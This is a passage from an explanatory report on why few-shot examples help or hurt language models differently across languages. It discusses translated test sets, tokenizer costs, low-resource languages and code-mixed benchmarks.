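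Comparing tasks and models within Ukrainian gives better evidence against the word-forms hypothesis. Qwen3 235B and Nemotron both gained from examples on Ukrainian news but lost heavily on Ukrainian court outcomes, even though the language's word forms are the same. Examples can also hurt in English, which has few word forms. Dwivedi and Soni found that Llama 4 Scout, a sibling of Maverick, dropped 18 points on English news with a single example. A study of one model in English and in other languages with rich word forms, such as Finnish or Turkish, would be more conclusive, and Ovcharov names such languages as a gap in the research.

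### Why translated tests should agree

Some of the stability comes from the design of the test. Only the language of the sentences changes:

- The sentences are translations of each other, so a sentence on the border between two topics is on that border in all four languages.
- The permitted answers are the same English words in every version.
- A model that adds an explanation to its answer can do so in any language, and an example with a one-word answer corrects this equally well in each.

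Results should therefore be similar across languages if examples mainly show the form of the answer, or if a model gives too much weight to one unusual example. Ovcharov describes the test sentences as parallel and seems to have used one set of seven examples per language. If those sets were also translations of each other, an unrepresentative geography example would have misled Maverick four times, and the four losses would be closer to one result than to four independent ones.

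The parser may also have added a difference between languages. It recognised topic names in English, and also in Ukrainian because some models answered in Ukrainian. A model that answered in Polish or Czech would often have been marked wrong until the examples showed it the English names. Ovcharov doesn't publish valid-output rates for the four languages, so it is unclear whether this contributed to gains such as Nemotron's 15.7 points in Polish.

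### Do models represent a task the same way in every language?

The effect could also be similar across languages because of how the model represents the task internally. In 2023, researchers found that a model condenses its examples into something like a single vector, a list of numbers in its hidden state that represents the task. When they copied this task vector into a run without examples, the model often did the task anyway. If Polish and Ukrainian examples of topic classification produce nearly the same vector, they should affect the answers in nearly the same way.

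The direct test of this idea would be to insert the vector from Polish examples into a Ukrainian prompt. Ovcharov's four-language study measured only accuracy, and the comparison of 12 models measured hidden states only in Ukrainian, so neither can confirm it.

Translating the examples gives indirect evidence. In *Beyond English*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) split each prompt into an instruction, a text to work on, examples and the requested output. They tested every combination of English and the original language for these parts, on four tasks and 35 languages in total.

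For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score correlated only weakly with the language of the examples, between −0.14 and +0.13 in every language and task, where a positive value favours the original language. The language of the text itself mattered far more for question answering, with correlations of up to 0.48. Much of what the examples contributed therefore remained after translation into English, as one would expect if the model extracts a language-independent description of the task.

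In question answering and in finding names of people and places, examples in the original language worked somewhat better than English ones, especially for languages with little training text. Examples in such a language can also show how names are spelled or answers are phrased in it, which a task description alone would not.

### Tokens per word

The same examples cost more tokens in some languages than in others, so languages offer another test of whether length does the harm. Ovcharov counted tokens per word on the same SIB-200 sentences in 25 languages, averaged over six tokenizers. English had 1.23, Polish 2.25, Czech 2.28, Ukrainian 2.66 and Greek 3.09. Seven examples of 25 words each contain 175 words, so they come to

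- 175 × 1.23 ≈ 215 tokens in English,
- 175 × 2.25 ≈ 394 in Polish,
- 175 × 2.66 ≈ 466 in Ukrainian.

If length caused the harm, the harm should increase from Polish to Czech to Ukrainian, as the token counts do. (Ovcharov did not publish a figure for Russian.) Only Nemotron's effects follow that order, and chance would produce it in about one model in six; the study tested seven. Maverick lost less in Czech than in Polish, although Czech takes slightly more tokens.

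This comparison is too narrow to settle the question. The Ukrainian examples are only about 70 tokens longer than the Polish ones, while the studies of long prompts added thousands of tokens. English and Greek would give a wider range, but Ovcharov did not run the few-shot test in either.

Token counts vary more between tokenizers within one language. Qwen3 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into nine tokens, and Llama 3.3 splits it into four. On Ukrainian news, Maverick needs about 2.16 tokens per word and Qwen3 32B about 3.62, so the same seven examples take up about 378 tokens for Maverick and 633 for Qwen3 32B. With these examples, Maverick lost 7.8 points and Qwen3 32B gained 3.9. The two models differ in many other ways, but the extra length and the broken-up words did not stop Qwen3 32B from benefiting.

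Lack of training text doesn't explain Maverick's losses either. CulturaX, a public collection of web text, has 737 billion tokens of Russian, 117 billion of Polish, 57 billion of Czech and 38 billion of Ukrainian. Maverick's worst loss was in Russian, which has by far the most text. CulturaX is only a rough guide to what Meta used for training.

### Languages that models barely know

Polish and Ukrainian have plenty of text compared with most of the 205 languages and dialects in SIB-200. In *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) tested three small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, on the same news topics in 20 of the languages that models represent worst. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model scored 83% in English, but in five languages with rare scripts, including Santali from India and N'Ko from West Africa,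 it scored below the 25% one would get by always choosing the most common topic.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary labelled examples with two kinds of help that contain no topic labels: a sentence in the language with its English translation, and an English translation of each word in the question. They call these prompts zero-shot, but a translated sentence is still a kind of example. It shows what the words mean but not how to assign topic labels.

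One translated sentence, chosen because it shared words with the test sentence, helped most in languages where the models were least accurate without it. Where accuracy without the example was below 30%, it added more than 22 points on average for each of the three models, and 36 points for Llama 3.2 3B on Santali. Where accuracy was above 30%, the average gain was under 7 points. On Kazakh, where Llama and Gemma 2 already scored about 60%, both lost 10 points. A randomly chosen translated sentence often lowered accuracy.

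The model may have gained the 36 points without learning much Santali. An example sentence that shares words with the test sentence often has the same topic, and its English translation may reveal that topic.

Which kind of example worked better depended on the starting point:

| Accuracy without help | Better prompt |
|---|---|
| Below 45% with all three models | Translations without labels, in most cases |
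| Above 45% | Labelled examples, in every case |

The languages above 45% included Urdu, Basque, Tatar and Kazakh. This makes sense if label information only helps a model that can read the text. An example that labels a Santali sentence "health" is of little use to a model that can't recognise the word for hospital in it. Labelled examples were also better than no examples in many of the weakest languages, so the language mostly affected which help was best rather than whether examples helped.

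Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for reading comprehension in the 11 languages for which they had data, though they tested only Llama 3.2 3B and the gains were smaller. Word-by-word translations no longer helped. A single topical word can reveal the subject of a news sentence, but answering a question about a passage requires understanding more of the text.

Length may matter more in these languages than in the Slavic ones. DeepSeek's tokenizer splits Santali almost into single bytes, and one letter can take several bytes. Using two to five translated sentences instead of one was less likely to help in languages that need many tokens. The models also know those languages least, so the correlation can't show whether the cause was token count or unfamiliarity.

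### When the sign changes with the language

Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*, tested 14 older models with 0.56 to 7.5 billion weights on SIB-200 in 204 languages. The few-shot prompts included two examples for each topic, written in the test language. Each model's answer was the one of the seven labels to which it assigned the highest probability, so no answer could be marked wrong because of its format.

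Examples helped the XGLM models in the 30 languages that their developers list in the training data and hurt them in the others. BLOOM and BLOOMZ, which were trained on 46 languages, improved in both groups. Because the scoring removed any benefit from correcting the form, XGLM's decline must come from poorer choices of topic. Pokharel and colleagues could not explain why XGLM differed.

Prompt length may be one reason the effect differs across languages. XGLM accepts only 2,048 tokens, and 14 examples of 25 words each take up 1,750 of them in a language that needs five tokens per word. Pokharel and colleagues used only two examples per topic for this reason.

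They also found that smaller models suffered most from examples in languages with little text. Training on a closely related language partly made up for the lack of text. The largest XGLM and BLOOMZ models were not trained on Asturian, which is close to Spanish, but scored 0.52 on it, against 0.56 for Spanish. They scored only 0.32 on Croatian, which has more text in general but no close relative among the languages they were trained on. What a model learns about a task therefore seems to carry over to another language only as far as the model can process the words of that language.

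Few-shot examples can help a model in some languages and hurt it in English on the same task. A 2024 study of 56 languages by Zhang and colleagues included PAWS-X, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Four examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 2 13B on PAWS-X by 2.3 points in Japanese and 1.3 in Korean, but lowered it by 10.3 points in English. These are averages over three random draws of examples, so a single unlucky set is unlikely to explain the difference.

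For this base model too, Zhang and colleagues chose the most probable permitted answer, which excludes replies in the wrong form. Perhaps performance could drop more in English because it started higher. In the chart of individual languages, the same examples helped some models and hurt others within a single language, so the results don't fit a simple ranking of languages.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the effect of examples depends on the model's training languages. The researchers gave models 0, 1, 3 or 5 examples in 12 languages. Up to three examples helped the Gemma and Qwen models, which were trained on many languages. Examples didn't help OLMo, which was trained mostly on English, and sometimes lowered its scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that OLMo had trouble using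 text in languages it barely knows. They report averages over languages, so their figures can't show whether OLMo gained in English and lost elsewhere.

Mondshine and colleagues compared groups of languages and found that, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, examples helped on all four tasks. On three of them, languages with a large share of GPT-3's training data gained more than the rest, but the test material for those tasks also differed by language. Summaries came from different news articles in each language, and the African languages had a different name recognition test from the European ones. High-resource languages did not gain more on the fourth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which was the only task that used translations of the same items for all the languages. The larger gains in high-resource languages may therefore partly reflect easier or differently written tests.

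### Correcting the form works in most languages, and teaching the task does not

Tests on text that mixes two languages separate the two effects of examples. In *CodeMixBench*, Yang and Chai (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo replace some words and phrases in English test questions with their equivalents in another language, as bilingual speakers often do. They then tested 13 models with zero, one, two or five examples. The full benchmark covers 18 languages.

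On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and the base version of Llama 3 8B all improved sharply with the first example, because without one they had not given their answers in the required format. The improvement appeared in English alone and in English mixed with Chinese, Hindi, Spanish or Arabic. The effect was similar because the models needed to be shown the format in every case, and one example was enough to do that.

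On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 improved with more examples when the questions were entirely in English. When the questions mixed English with another language, these models did worse with one or two examples than with none. Even with five examples, they still scored lower than with none when the other language was Chinese, Arabic or one of the Indian languages. The GPT and Llama 3 models generally gained from examples on the same mixed questions, so the languages alone do not explain the loss.

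With one example, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 answered 61.5% of questions correctly in English and 56% to 60% when they mixed English with Spanish, French, German or Dutch, but only 38% to 47% when they mixed it with Chinese, Arabic or the Indian languages. The lower scores show that the model understood those mixtures less well, so an example written in one may add more confusion than information. The comparison with English is looser than SIB-200's because the English-only questions were a random sample of the original exam, not exact counterparts of the mixed ones.

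Even the form can depend on the language, because a model may answer in the wrong one. Mondshine and colleagues saw a model reply *vinculación*, a Spanish word for "entailment", where the scoring program accepted only the English label. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in the requested language in 96% of summaries but only 56% of question-answering cases. This problem is rare with English prompts, so a test in English is unlikely to reveal it. An example with its answer in the right language can correct it, as can an explicit instruction if the model follows it.

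A written instruction about the form of the answer can also replace examples in most languages, but not for every model. With the more precise instruction that Zhang and colleagues wrote for XQuAD, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no longer needed examples in most of the 12 languages, but Llama 2-Chat still needed them in every language except Greek and Hindi.
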